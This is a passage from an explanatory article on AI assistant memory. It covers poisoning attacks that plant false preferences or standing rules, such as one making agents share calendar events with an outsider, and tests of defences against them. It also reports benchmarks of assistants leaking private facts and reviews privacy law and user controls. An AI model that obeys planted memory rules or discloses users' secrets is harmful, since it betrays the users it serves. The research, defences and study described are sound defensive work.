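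The problem here is where the preference came from. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the original post. When Bu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna review the posts for security risks, it flagged none of them, but it flagged every post written in the style of *Hidden in Memory*.

When the posts were worded more simply, Mem0 attributed more than 90% of the entries correctly, so the high error rates describe text designed to confuse. The same mistake could still happen without an attacker. A friend's email might quote an old message from someone who says they love sushi, and an assistant connected to the user's mail could save this as the user's own preference. The next time the user asked for dinner, it would look for a sushi restaurant.

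### Confirming a memory before saving it

The simplest defence is to ask the user before saving anything from an outside source. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested a reminder to do this on two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. The reminder also told the agents to get confirmation before disclosing information because of a stored rule. The planted rule made them share new calendar events with an outsider. The table shows how often they stored it:

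| Agent | Source of the text | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Image | 65.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Code | PDF | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Code | Plain text | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| OpenClaw | Image | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenClaw | PDF | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenClaw | Plain text | 100.0% | 66.7% |

The reminder worked well for images and PDFs but much less well for plain text. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to treat images and PDFs as untrusted because they have to open these files with a separate tool, whereas plain text goes straight into the context.

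Once the rule was in memory, the reminder hardly helped. Claude Code shared the event in 96.7% of later sessions with or without the reminder, and OpenClaw's rate fell only from 97.8% to 96.7%. These tests covered only the calendar, but they fit the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which treated documents much more cautiously than memories. When the user later asks for a new event, the assistant probably treats the rule as something the user already approved.

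The model may ignore a reminder to seek confirmation, but software could enforce it by blocking the write until the user agrees. However, based on the donated ChatGPT histories, confirming every memory would add about two questions to each conversation that produces any, and people might soon approve them without reading. Asking only about memories from outside sources, and showing the source, would help. Someone who likes the Harbour Grill might agree to save "User prefers the Harbour Grill", but hesitate on learning that the note came from the restaurant's website.

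### Separating and screening outside text

Another approach is to mark outside text as untrusted before the model reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this reduced the rate at which GPT-5.5 wrote preferences and beliefs from such text into memory from 99.8% to 4.6%, but GPT-5.4's rate fell only from 99.4% to 69.6%. Instructions that they optimised to resist these attacks worked better, reducing the rate to 6.2% or less for every model. When they adapted the attack to the new instructions, the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6 but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

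Marking outside text also depends on identifying which text came from outside. The links Microsoft found put their request into the box where the user normally types, so a system that trusts everything in that box would accept it.

Programs that scan for malicious instructions often miss malicious text that looks like ordinary information. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested four such detectors. The best caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signs, but only 43% of those that posed as ordinary facts or past experience. Retraining the detectors on memory attacks helped only modestly. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that a filter also has to judge each memory without knowing what it will later be combined with. For example, one note might say that the user trusts a certain review site, and another that the site ranks the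 Harbour Grill first. Each looks harmless, but together they could lead the assistant to choose that restaurant for the user.

Saving fewer memories is a more dependable protection. Dash, Ge and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes, an agent that saves memories more freely and loads them automatically at the start of each session, using the same language model for both. Attacks got a memory into OpenClaw 34% of the time and into Hermes 67% of the time. A stored memory affected a later session in 17% of cases with OpenClaw and 65% with Hermes. However, an assistant that saves less is also less useful.

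### Labels that survive rewriting

Provenance labels would let an assistant treat a note from a website differently from one the user dictated. The system has to attach them when it writes the memory, because assistants usually reword what they save. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that summarises a web page in its own words, so the note later reads like the agent's own memory. According to *Utility Under Attack* (2026), that paper includes a computer-checked proof that checking only a memory's content or the chain of entries it came from cannot reliably protect against this.

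The paper proposes tying a memory's authority, meaning what the memory can justify doing, to its original source. Independent confirmation can raise that authority, but rewording the memory can't. In the paper's tests, this stopped every attack without reducing normal usefulness. Under this rule, a note from the Harbour Grill's website could lead an agent to suggest the restaurant, but not to book it without asking.

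Such a system depends on accurate labels. Bu and colleagues had memory systems mark whether each entry belonged to their own user or to someone else. Mem0 assigned 92% of the misleading entries to its own user, and two other systems did so for all of them. The posts were already correctly labeled with their publisher, so a system has to record whose preference a text describes as well as who supplied it.

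A memory can be false even when its source is recorded correctly. Some systems add a cryptographic signature to show which component wrote an entry, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a hijacked plugin with permission to write can sign a false one. A program or the user can catch some false entries by reviewing memories after they are stored. The reviewer needs to see the source, though, because "User prefers the Harbour Grill" looks the same whether the user said it, a stranger said it or the restaurant planted it.

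## What a profile reveals and where the information travels

An assistant can disclose information from its memory to other people. Suppose a user planning meals tells their assistant that they are avoiding alcohol, raw fish and unpasteurised cheese until June, and the assistant saves a note. Anyone who reads the note could infer that the user is pregnant. A week later, a colleague writes to arrange a team dinner, and the assistant replies for the user, listing the foods and the end date.

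An assistant creates separate privacy problems when it saves a note about a user, infers a pregnancy and emails a list to the user's colleague. Deleting the note would solve the storage problem, but the assistant might still infer the pregnancy from the user's calendar, and the colleague would still have the email.

### What assistants store and what they show

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people, using a list of 83 personal attributes that ranged from diet to immigration status, and chose unusual details that an assistant could hardly guess. The invented users mentioned these details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember anything. With access to old chats switched off, the researchers then looked at the page where users can see their memories, asked the assistant what it remembered,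 and asked about each attribute separately. The table shows the share of attributes they found:

| Assistant | Shown on the memory page | Revealed by specific questions | Found by any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details on their memory pages but revealed about a third of them when asked, so a user who relied on the page would have underestimated how much information either assistant had. ChatGPT's page showed only about half of the details the researchers found. The saved notes that Dash and colleagues studied, 28% of which contained personal data, may therefore be only part of what ChatGPT stores.

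The invented users revealed far more about themselves in a short time than most people do, so these percentages don't describe a typical account. But people can also reveal things by accident. When the invented users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember", Copilot's total rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude began storing some names, phone numbers or email addresses, where before it had stored none.

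### Whether a fact belongs in a message

People tell their doctors things they would hide from their employers, so privacy must mean more than secrecy. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed this idea into the theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 law review article. On her account, passing on information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) lists what these norms depend on: the type of information, who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, and the terms of sharing, such as confidentiality.

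*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a fictional man, Douglas Perry, who earns $72,000 a year and has mild high blood pressure. His doctor needs to know about his blood pressure to plan a physical examination, but doesn't need to know his income. The reverse is true for a financial adviser planning his investments. Marking either fact as always private or always public would therefore give the wrong result in a message to one of them.

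The benchmark has ten invented people, each with an average of 147 attributes and about 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 labeled each attribute as necessary or inappropriate for each task, answering as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept a label only if all three agreed, which limited the test to fairly clear cases. Each model then received all of a person's memories and wrote every message five times.

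A violation means a fact appeared at least once in a message where it didn't belong. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
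| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The violation rates are high partly because a single leak counts. If a fact has probability p of leaking in any one message, its chance of leaking at least once in n messages is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message independently has a 0.5% chance of revealing a secret, the chance of at least one disclosure is 18% after 40 messages and 63% after 200. Counting a single disclosure as a failure is a strict way to score a model, but it is sensible for secrets, because a landlord who has learned something can't unlearn it.

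GPT-5 leaked 9.6% of the facts when it wrote 40 messages once each, and 25.1% when it wrote each message five times. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, the second figure would have been about 40%, so some facts must have been much more likely to leak than others. Many leaks involved the right subject but too much detail. In messages to a university's financial aid office, for example, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14.3% of the inappropriate ones. Other messages were indiscreet, such as one that told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence.

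Telling GPT-5 to protect privacy reduced violations but also made the model leave out more of the necessary facts. Instructions worked better in BenchPreS, where models had to decide whether a joke or a nickname suited a formal letter. That is probably easier than judging how much financial detail an aid office needs.

### Newer tests of what assistants pass on

The models in that table are now old, and no real recipient was involved. Jarin and colleagues tested whether memories would reach an actual inbox, using prompts designed to make Gemini include them in emails. They counted a fact as leaked only if it was absent from the current conversation. Gemini leaked the fact in 31.9% of tests, and it leaked 71% of the facts at least once. The leaked facts included a home address, a mother's maiden name and treatment after a miscarriage. Since the prompts were adversarial, the result shows that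 such leaks are possible but not how often they occur in ordinary emails. The other four assistants did not send emails on their own during the study, so the researchers couldn't compare them.

Training an assistant to fill gaps without asking can make it worse at judging what information to share. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of several models on the same 3,000 office requests. One version asked for confirmation before using information from emails or files, and the other decided what was relevant without asking. None of the training examples contained a privacy violation. The more independent version's accuracy on a test of appropriate sharing fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original model, and its accuracy on CIMemories fell by about 15%. The version that asked first lost less than 1.5%. These were older models, including GPT-4o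 mini, but the comparison isolates the effect of independence well because both versions solved the same tasks.

Information can also spread when people share an agent or its memory. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents serving several users, adding a shared memory store raised the rate of improper information exposure from 11.0% to 36.5%. With private memories, the rate was 10.1%. The agents with shared memory also completed their tasks more fully, so a company would have a reason to choose them.

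### Secrets spread over several conversations

An assistant can also reveal something that its user never said. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session the user mentions the code they used to book it, and in a third they come across a public directory where the code is listed as a counselling programme at a named clinic. None of these sessions reveals much alone, but together they show where and when the user is going for counselling. When the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling even though the list doesn't require it.

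The paper's benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases of this kind. The researchers checked that the full history revealed the secret and no single session did. Six memory systems processed the sessions in order, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then carried out an ordinary task using the memories each system retrieved. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers gave the whole secret and linked it to the right person.

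Disclosure rates ranged from 5.9% for LangMem to 13.9% for A-MEM, compared with 22.9% when the model read the full history. Memory systems reduced the risk overall, partly because they failed to store or retrieve some of the clues. But every system also had cases in which the model disclosed the secret when it used memories but not when it read the full history. These accounted for 15 of A-MEM's 40 disclosures. Grouping a few related notes can make a connection easier to see than it was in the original conversations. Larger models didn't remove the problem, since all seven tested disclosed some secrets with every memory system.

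This is difficult to prevent when the system writes the memory. An appointment date is harmless when the user mentions it, and the system can't predict that a later session will explain the booking code. A rule against storing sensitive facts would have allowed all of these notes.

### What an answer reveals without stating it

Tests such as CIMemories check whether a fact appears in the text of an answer. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether an answer can reveal information without stating it, in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They put a secret number in the context of eight models, told the models to protect it and sent them ordinary requests. All eight refused to give the number when asked for it directly.

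The researchers then trained a separate program on each model's answers, and it often recovered the secret. It identified every two-digit number for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6, it also identified 82% of four-digit numbers, which a random guess would get right once in 10,000 tries. A likely explanation is that a model trying to protect a number avoids writing it, even where it would sometimes have appeared by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more when the instructions were more emphatic. The program identified 64.3% of individual digits under a long confidentiality policy, but did no better than chance under a one-line instruction.

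The practical danger for user profiles is smaller than these figures suggest. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended requests leaked almost nothing about the numbers. Fairoze and colleagues also tried to detect which personal memories Claude Opus 4.6 had in its context when it wrote routine messages for one invented user. Their program detected 63.8% of the memories that were present, but wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent. It detected 14.0% of the memories when it was allowed only as many false alarms as a program that looked for explicit mentions, which detected 8.2%. The difference is real, but someone using the program would learn little from a single message.

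### How people react to inferences about them

Some people are glad to have an assistant infer things about them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows what a model could infer from it, with links to the messages behind each inference. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users tried it and each rated about twelve inferences, for 215 ratings in total. Participants chose half of their inferences themselves, and the other half were those the tool had ranked as most sensitive.

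The 18 participants were mostly curious, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They rated 77% of the inferences accurate. Comfort averaged 4.82 for the least surprising and least intrusive inferences, and 1.74 for those that were both surprising and intrusive. When an inference surprised participants, they tended to ask how the system could have known.

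Participants thought that 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about their family. Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable, including one that presented a single request as a habit. The participant wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." A user could make the same complaint about the note on quiet restaurants.

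People wanted to correct wrong inferences and restrict who could use accurate ones. Average comfort was 3.75 for use by the AI company, 2.58 for use by advertisers and 2.34 for use by outside services that would act on the inferences. The low comfort with outside services is awkward for personal agents, which rely on such services for much of their work.

The sample was small, and people who object strongly to profiling are unlikely to share their chat history for a study. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, so they may differ from those in OpenAI's own profiles. The average comfort level is therefore weak evidence about users in general. The preference for keeping inferences within the company is more convincing, because the same people rated all three uses.

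### Who has to disclose the most

Memory has greater benefits and greater risks for people who have to explain more about themselves to get a useful answer. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used AI assistants or had cut back on using them. Seven welcomed not having to explain their needs again. One had told ChatGPT about their wheelchair and was pleased when it later suggested accessible outings without a reminder.

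The same memories turned up where they didn't belong. One participant used separate personas for nutrition and mental health within one assistant. When the participant asked where to have dinner with a friend, the assistant answered that the food didn't fit their diet. Another participant found that every answer about a trip recommended the same wheelchair taxi company, even when the question was about something else.

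Avoiding memory also has drawbacks. One participant used ChatGPT without an account and had to describe their conditions again in every session. Another, who is blind, said they could be cautious because they had a sighted spouse and a paid interpreting service, which many blind people lack. A non-disabled user can often get an adequate dinner suggestion without disclosing anything about their body, but someone who can't climb stairs has to mention it or risk being sent to a restaurant they can't enter. These experiences show why an option to switch memory off is less useful to some users than to others, though twelve interviews are too few to establish how common such experiences are.

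### What the law covers

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In the Nowak case (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. An assistant's guess that someone prefers quiet restaurants is an assessment of that person, so it very probably counts even if it is wrong. In YS (2014), the court had held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data, but a user profile describes a person much more directly than such an analysis does.

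Stricter rules apply to data revealing health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and certain other traits. A company may process such data only under an exception, such as explicit consent. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required declarations of private interests to be published online, including the names of people's partners. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the Court held that the stricter rules also cover data that reveal such a trait indirectly.

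Later rulings confirmed this broad approach. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that the rules apply whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the buyer may be ordering for someone else. By this reasoning, a list of foods to avoid until June would probably be health data, and a long record of bookings at kosher restaurants might be data about religion. It is debatable how much of an ordinary activity history the stricter rules cover, because almost any record reveals something if an AI model analyzes it closely enough.

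The right to a copy of one's data extends beyond what a settings page shows, so it should cover stored details that an assistant reveals only when asked. People can also have inaccurate data corrected, and European regulators' guidelines apply this right to both profiles and the data used to create them. It is less clear what makes an inference inaccurate. If a user objects that "probably prefers quiet restaurants" is wrong about them, the company could argue that the entry correctly records the system's estimate.

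The GDPR also restricts using data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that this restriction captures only part of contextual integrity, which also considers who receives the information and on what terms. If a company defines its purpose as personalisation, an email telling a colleague about a user's diet might fit that purpose but still break the norms under which the user mentioned it.

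In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. A leaked draft would have limited the stricter rules to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, largely reversing the effect of C-184/20, but the published proposal left this out. It did include a rule letting companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. This could obstruct research like that of Dash and colleagues, which depended on access requests.

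In the United States, protection depends mainly on state laws and on federal laws for particular sectors. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers but generally not a diagnosis that someone types into a consumer chatbot. California's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to profile someone's preferences or characteristics. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences, and Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information. Under a clarification in effect since January 2025, AI systems can contain personal information if they can output it. Colorado generally requires consent for sensitive inferences, such as a person's religion inferred from their location.

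### Storing memories locally and storing less

The specific detail that makes the note about foods to avoid until June useful also reveals something about the user. A profile detailed enough to replace a user's instructions can harm the user if it reaches the wrong person.

Whether a fact is worth storing depends on both sides of this trade-off. Let k be the number of later requests that need the fact, b the effort saved each time, P the probability that the fact eventually reaches someone who shouldn't have it, and H the harm if it does. Storing the fact is worthwhile when:

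k × b > P × H

Suppose a note saves one unit of effort on each of 20 bookings, and P is 9.6%, GPT-5's average over 40 messages. Storing the note is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about 208 units. The harm from a colleague learning about a gluten allergy would be far below that, but the harm from an employer learning about a pregnancy might not be.

Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of remembered facts a task needed constant and gradually added others that were inappropriate to share. GPT-5's privacy violations rose steadily, but its messages became no more complete.

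One response is to keep memories on the user's device, where a breach at the AI company cannot expose them. Many people seem to care where their information goes. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents preferred an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the AI neither saved nor shared the images, but only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI if it shared them with a technology company.

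Storing a profile on the device protects the stored copy, but the most capable models run in data centres, so the device still has to send them the notes needed for a request. Even a model running entirely on a phone would read the note about food before answering the colleague. The leaks in CIMemories and MemJoin came from how models used memories in their context, so storing the memories locally would not prevent them.

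Data minimisation means collecting and using no more personal data than a purpose requires, and the GDPR makes it a legal principle. Claude's default of not storing health information is an example. Yang and colleagues tested several ways to limit information after a system had stored it. The table shows the share of MemJoin cases in which the agent disclosed the secret and the share in which it completed the task, using A-MEM and another memory system, MemGPT:

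| Measure | A-MEM: disclosed | A-MEM: completed | MemGPT: disclosed | MemGPT: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.2% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Mask personal details | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Retrieve only one memory | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Remove names that link memories | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Check the answer before sending it | 0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

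Masking personal details stopped the disclosures, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Removing the names and codes that linked one memory to another worked better, although the agent also refused more requests. Checking the finished answer led to the most completed tasks and almost eliminated disclosures. Most of the improvement in completion came from tasks that required the agent to leave out unrelated personal information, so the check didn't noticeably improve the rest of the agent's work. Completion rates were low throughout, perhaps partly because the model was small.

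The researchers told the program that checked the answers what the agent was allowed to disclose in each task, but a real assistant would not be told this. Before replying about the team dinner, it would have to ask the user or work out for itself that the colleague may know about the cheese but not about June.

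## Inspecting, correcting and overriding the profile

The user knows what the colleague may hear, so one way to prevent such leaks is to let users manage their own profiles. For a profile to stay under the user's control, they have to be able to see it, find out which entries shaped an answer, correct an entry, keep a topic out, set the profile aside for one task, delete an entry, and take the profile to another assistant. The table compares the main controls, using help pages from OpenAI and Anthropic and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*:

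| Control | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the profile | Summary, plus a list of saved memories on some accounts | Summary sorted into categories | List of short topic files |
| Correct an entry | Type a correction or highlight the text | Edit the details directly | Edit the file or tell Claude in a chat |
| Keep a topic out | "Don't mention this again" | Discuss it in a temporary chat | Sensitive topics stay out unless the user opts in |
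| Set the profile aside | Unpersonalised temporary chat | Turn memory off | Pause memory |
| Delete an entry | Delete it and every other copy | Delete it from the summary, and delete the chat | Delete the topic file |
| Move the profile | Ask ChatGPT to list what it remembers | Import from other assistants | Import and export |

Gemini's summary is the newest of these pages. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that it covers the user's background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and includes a history of changes. Officially it is for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge also found it working on a free account abroad, in a browser though not in the mobile app. When Jarin and colleagues audited Gemini in the summer, its memory page showed none of the details of their invented users, so the new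 summary is a clear improvement if it shows what Gemini has stored.

Claude excludes the most from memory by default, but a single setting covers everything Anthropic treats as sensitive, so a user who turns it on to have Claude remember a gluten allergy also allows it to store their religion and politics. Claude notifies the user each time it saves sensitive information, so they can review it. It excludes a few subjects, such as immigration status and criminal history, whatever the user chooses.

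ChatGPT users who want to set the profile aside have to choose an unpersonalised chat before it starts. Someone who notices halfway through that their profile is skewing the suggestions has to start again. They could type "ignore what you know about my tastes", but this may not work. When Hannoon and colleagues told models to ignore memories unless they were clearly necessary, the leakage rate fell by only about half.

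### What the pages leave out

ChatGPT's memory summary does not show everything the system uses. OpenAI calls it a high-level view and says it may omit details that matter less, don't suit a summary, or come from sources ChatGPT doesn't list individually. This fits the audit, in which ChatGPT's memory page showed about half of the details the researchers found. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable for a summary. If sensitive subjects count, the summary leaves out some of the entries that users most need to check.

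When ChatGPT uses personal context, it may list items that contributed to the answer, such as a past chat or an email, under Sources below the answer. The user can sometimes mark an item as not relevant. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Claude links to past chats when it refers to them. Gemini's history of changes can show how an entry has changed, but not whether the entry affected a particular answer.

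A complete list of the memories that influenced an answer would be hard to produce, because a memory can influence an answer without appearing in it. If the note "User prefers quiet restaurants" leads an assistant to drop every lively place from a shortlist, the user sees only the remaining suggestions, with no mention of noise. To detect the note's influence, the system would have to run the request again without it and compare the answers, which takes at least one extra run for each memory it checks.

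### Following one deleted fact

Suppose the user who was avoiding alcohol, raw fish and unpasteurised cheese until June finds the note among ChatGPT's saved memories and deletes it. The information could survive in several other places:

1. **The original chat.** Deleting a saved memory leaves the conversation it came from, and ChatGPT can draw on past chats.
2. **The memory summary.** The background process may already have written that the user follows a restricted diet.
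3. **Files and connected apps.** A meal plan may be in the user's ChatGPT library, and the reply to the colleague is in their email.
4. **Inferences.** The profile might describe the user as expecting a baby in June. That sentence has no words about food in it, so someone looking for "cheese" would miss it.
5. **Logs.** OpenAI may keep records of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

OpenAI tells users who want ChatGPT to forget something to remove it from the summary, saved memories, chats, library files and connected apps. A user with an independent 80% chance of finding and removing each of five copies has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of removing all five. A single remaining copy can also restore the others. For example, if a user deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off, then later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

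"Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to the information but doesn't delete it, so a user who stops seeing it mentioned could easily assume it was deleted.

The companies also differ in what happens when a user deletes a chat. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it. Anthropic says that Claude's memories remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from. Claude's older system removed deleted conversations from its summary within 24 hours, so someone used to that system might delete a chat about looking for a new job without realising that Claude still remembers the job search.

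These controls don't affect some copies of the data. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Deleting an email from Gmail may take days to affect Gemini, and deleting Gemini's records doesn't remove what Gemini has already passed to other apps.

Removing a fact's influence can be harder than removing its text. With a log of bookings, the system can just recalculate. If the user deletes one of the 18 trattoria dinners, 17 of the remaining 19 bookings are for trattorias, and the estimated probability falls from 0.84 to 17.5/21, or 0.83. A prose profile has no such counts, so the system would have to know which remarks each sentence was based on and rewrite the sentence without the deleted remark. Links to the original messages, like those QUMem keeps, would make this easier.

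### Whether people find the controls

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) watched 15 people deal with information they didn't want an assistant to keep. All used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant to forget something. The test assistant had a page for inspecting and deleting memories, but only three people found it without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information, two deleted the conversation, and the others tried something else or took no clear action.

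With so few participants, the true share of users who would find the page could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. The page was part of a prototype, and similar pages in commercial products may be easier to find. But the task gave participants a reason to look for it, which people rarely have in ordinary use.

ChatGPT and Claude both accept requests to forget saved memories, but users can have difficulty telling whether a request worked. One participant checked by asking the assistant whether it could still recall the information, and another complained of deleting something twice without seeing any confirmation.

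Review pages give users little control if few people open them and the pages omit much of what the system has stored. If one user in five opened the page, and it showed half of the stored details, users would see only about a tenth of the details stored about them. They would still have to recognise any mistakes and correct them. A review page is useful to someone who already suspects an error, but it is a poor safeguard for everyone else.

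### Rules about what not to remember

Xu and colleagues propose that users instead set rules before the system stores anything. To find out what such rules should cover, they surveyed 146 people in the United States who had wanted an assistant to forget something. Participants described 179 incidents, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories. Some categories, such as health and finances, are familiar from privacy law, while others, such as negative self-image and tensions with friends or colleagues, are less familiar. The distinctions could be fine. For example, a person might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job.

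The researchers then built a system called FENCE. Users choose which of the 15 categories to protect, and all are selected at the start. A small language model checks each message, and if it finds a protected category, it keeps the whole conversation out of memory. By default, the conversation also disappears from the user's history after 24 hours. The user can instead keep it in the history without adding it to memory, or treat it as an ordinary chat.

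The same 15 people tried FENCE and the version with only a memory page, in varying order. Twelve rated their understanding of what the system remembered and why higher with FENCE. Ten rated FENCE more usable, and ten trusted it more. All three differences were statistically significant. Mental effort was lower with FENCE for seven people, higher for two and the same for six, a difference that could be due to chance. FENCE may not have reduced effort more clearly because choosing categories and deciding when to make exceptions also takes effort.

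These are impressions from a single session of about an hour, so they don't show how well FENCE protects people over time. A separate test on 1,300 messages measured how well models recognised the categories. Qwen3.5-9B, the model FENCE uses, found 82% of the categories that at least two of the three human reviewers had marked, and 68% of those it reported were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, and 66% of those it reported were correct. FENCE would therefore sometimes store what a user wanted to keep out, and often discard what they would have been happy to keep.

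Excluding whole conversations makes the second problem worse. One participant pointed out that a long-running chat can contain months of unrelated information, and another suggested removing only the sensitive details. Even a correct label can lead to the wrong result, for example when a novelist wants the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

Rules about topics also do little to prevent misunderstandings. FENCE might well have excluded the request for a quiet restaurant because it mentioned the mother's hearing, but this would have prevented the misleading note only by luck. "Give me bands like Nirvana" fits none of the 15 categories, so the system could still save it as a lasting preference.

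### Turning memories into text the user can edit

Promptile, the system Wan and colleagues built from their study of ChatGPT users' prompts, shows users their remembered preferences before they send a request. It divides useful instructions from past prompts into short fragments, such as "no more than fifty words", and stores each with the context in which the user wrote it. When the user starts a new prompt, Promptile scores each fragment:

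S = 0.7 × S_input + 0.3 × S_chat

S_input is the average of the new prompt's similarity to the fragment and its similarity to the fragment's original context. S_chat is the same average for the current conversation. Suppose "somewhere quiet" has a similarity of 0.8 to a request for dinner with friends, but its original context, a meal with a mother who is hard of hearing, has a similarity of only 0.4. The difference in context then lowers S_input from 0.8 to 0.6.

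Promptile retrieves 15 fragments. A language model removes the unsuitable ones and puts the rest in the input box, where the user can delete, rewrite or rearrange them. For example, a user who types "Book dinner for tomorrow night" might see "under $50 a head" and "somewhere quiet" added, and delete "somewhere quiet".

Sixteen students used Promptile for one reading task and ChatGPT with its memory on for another. With Promptile they typed an average of 51 characters per task, compared with 92 for ChatGPT. They took slightly longer to prepare their prompts (146 seconds compared with 137) but needed fewer exchanges (1.9 compared with 2.7). Only the typing difference was reported as significant. Participants also reported less frustration, and gave an average rating of 6.13 out of 7 to the statement that they could change, remove or override reused preferences.

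Fifteen of the 16 participants changed at least one suggestion. A system that applied the same preferences without showing them would have applied the unsuitable ones too. Once the user has checked and sent the suggested fragments, they are explicit instructions. The user has to check them every time, though, which makes sense for a detailed writing task but could take longer than typing "somewhere lively" in a dinner request. The participants were all students who used AI often, so other people may find the checking more tiresome.

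### Moving memories to another assistant

Users who can move their memories to another assistant are less dependent on one company. Claude and Gemini both offer a prompt that users paste into their old assistant, which then writes out the information it has stored about them. They copy the answer into the new assistant. Google describes this as a way to avoid starting from scratch, and Gemini can also import chat history.

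The new assistant receives only the details the old one lists, so anything missing from the old assistant's memory summary may be missing from the list too. The list may also fail to distinguish what the user said from what the system inferred. If the user pastes in a list that includes "User prefers quiet restaurants", the new assistant might treat that line as the user's own statement, even if the old assistant had inferred it. A preference planted by an outsider could gain credibility in the same way. Anthropic reduces this risk by asking, in its prompt, for the date of each memory and the user's own words where possible, but a system that stored only its own summary may no longer have those words.

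Moving a profile in this way also leaves the original in place. The user still has to delete it, with the difficulties that involves.

### Which source should win

Even an accurate profile will sometimes conflict with a request. OpenAI lists the sources that ChatGPT's memory can use but gives no order of precedence among them. A sensible order would be:

1. the current request
2. standing text the user wrote
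3. memories the user asked the system to save
4. notes, profiles and patterns the system inferred

The current request takes precedence over the profile because a user model is meant to predict what the user wants, and the assistant does not need to predict what the user has just said. A stated preference should take precedence over an inferred one because the user chose the words and meant them as guidance, whereas an inference may rest on remarks the user has forgotten making.

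The order applies separately to each detail. Suppose the user writes, "Book dinner for tomorrow night, somewhere lively. Up to $80 a head is fine." Their custom instructions set a limit of $50 and a time no earlier than 7:30, and the system has also inferred some preferences:

| Detail | Current request | Custom instructions | Inferred from memory or history | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to $80 | Under $50 | Usually about $35 | Up to $80 |
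| Atmosphere | Lively | – | Quiet | Lively |
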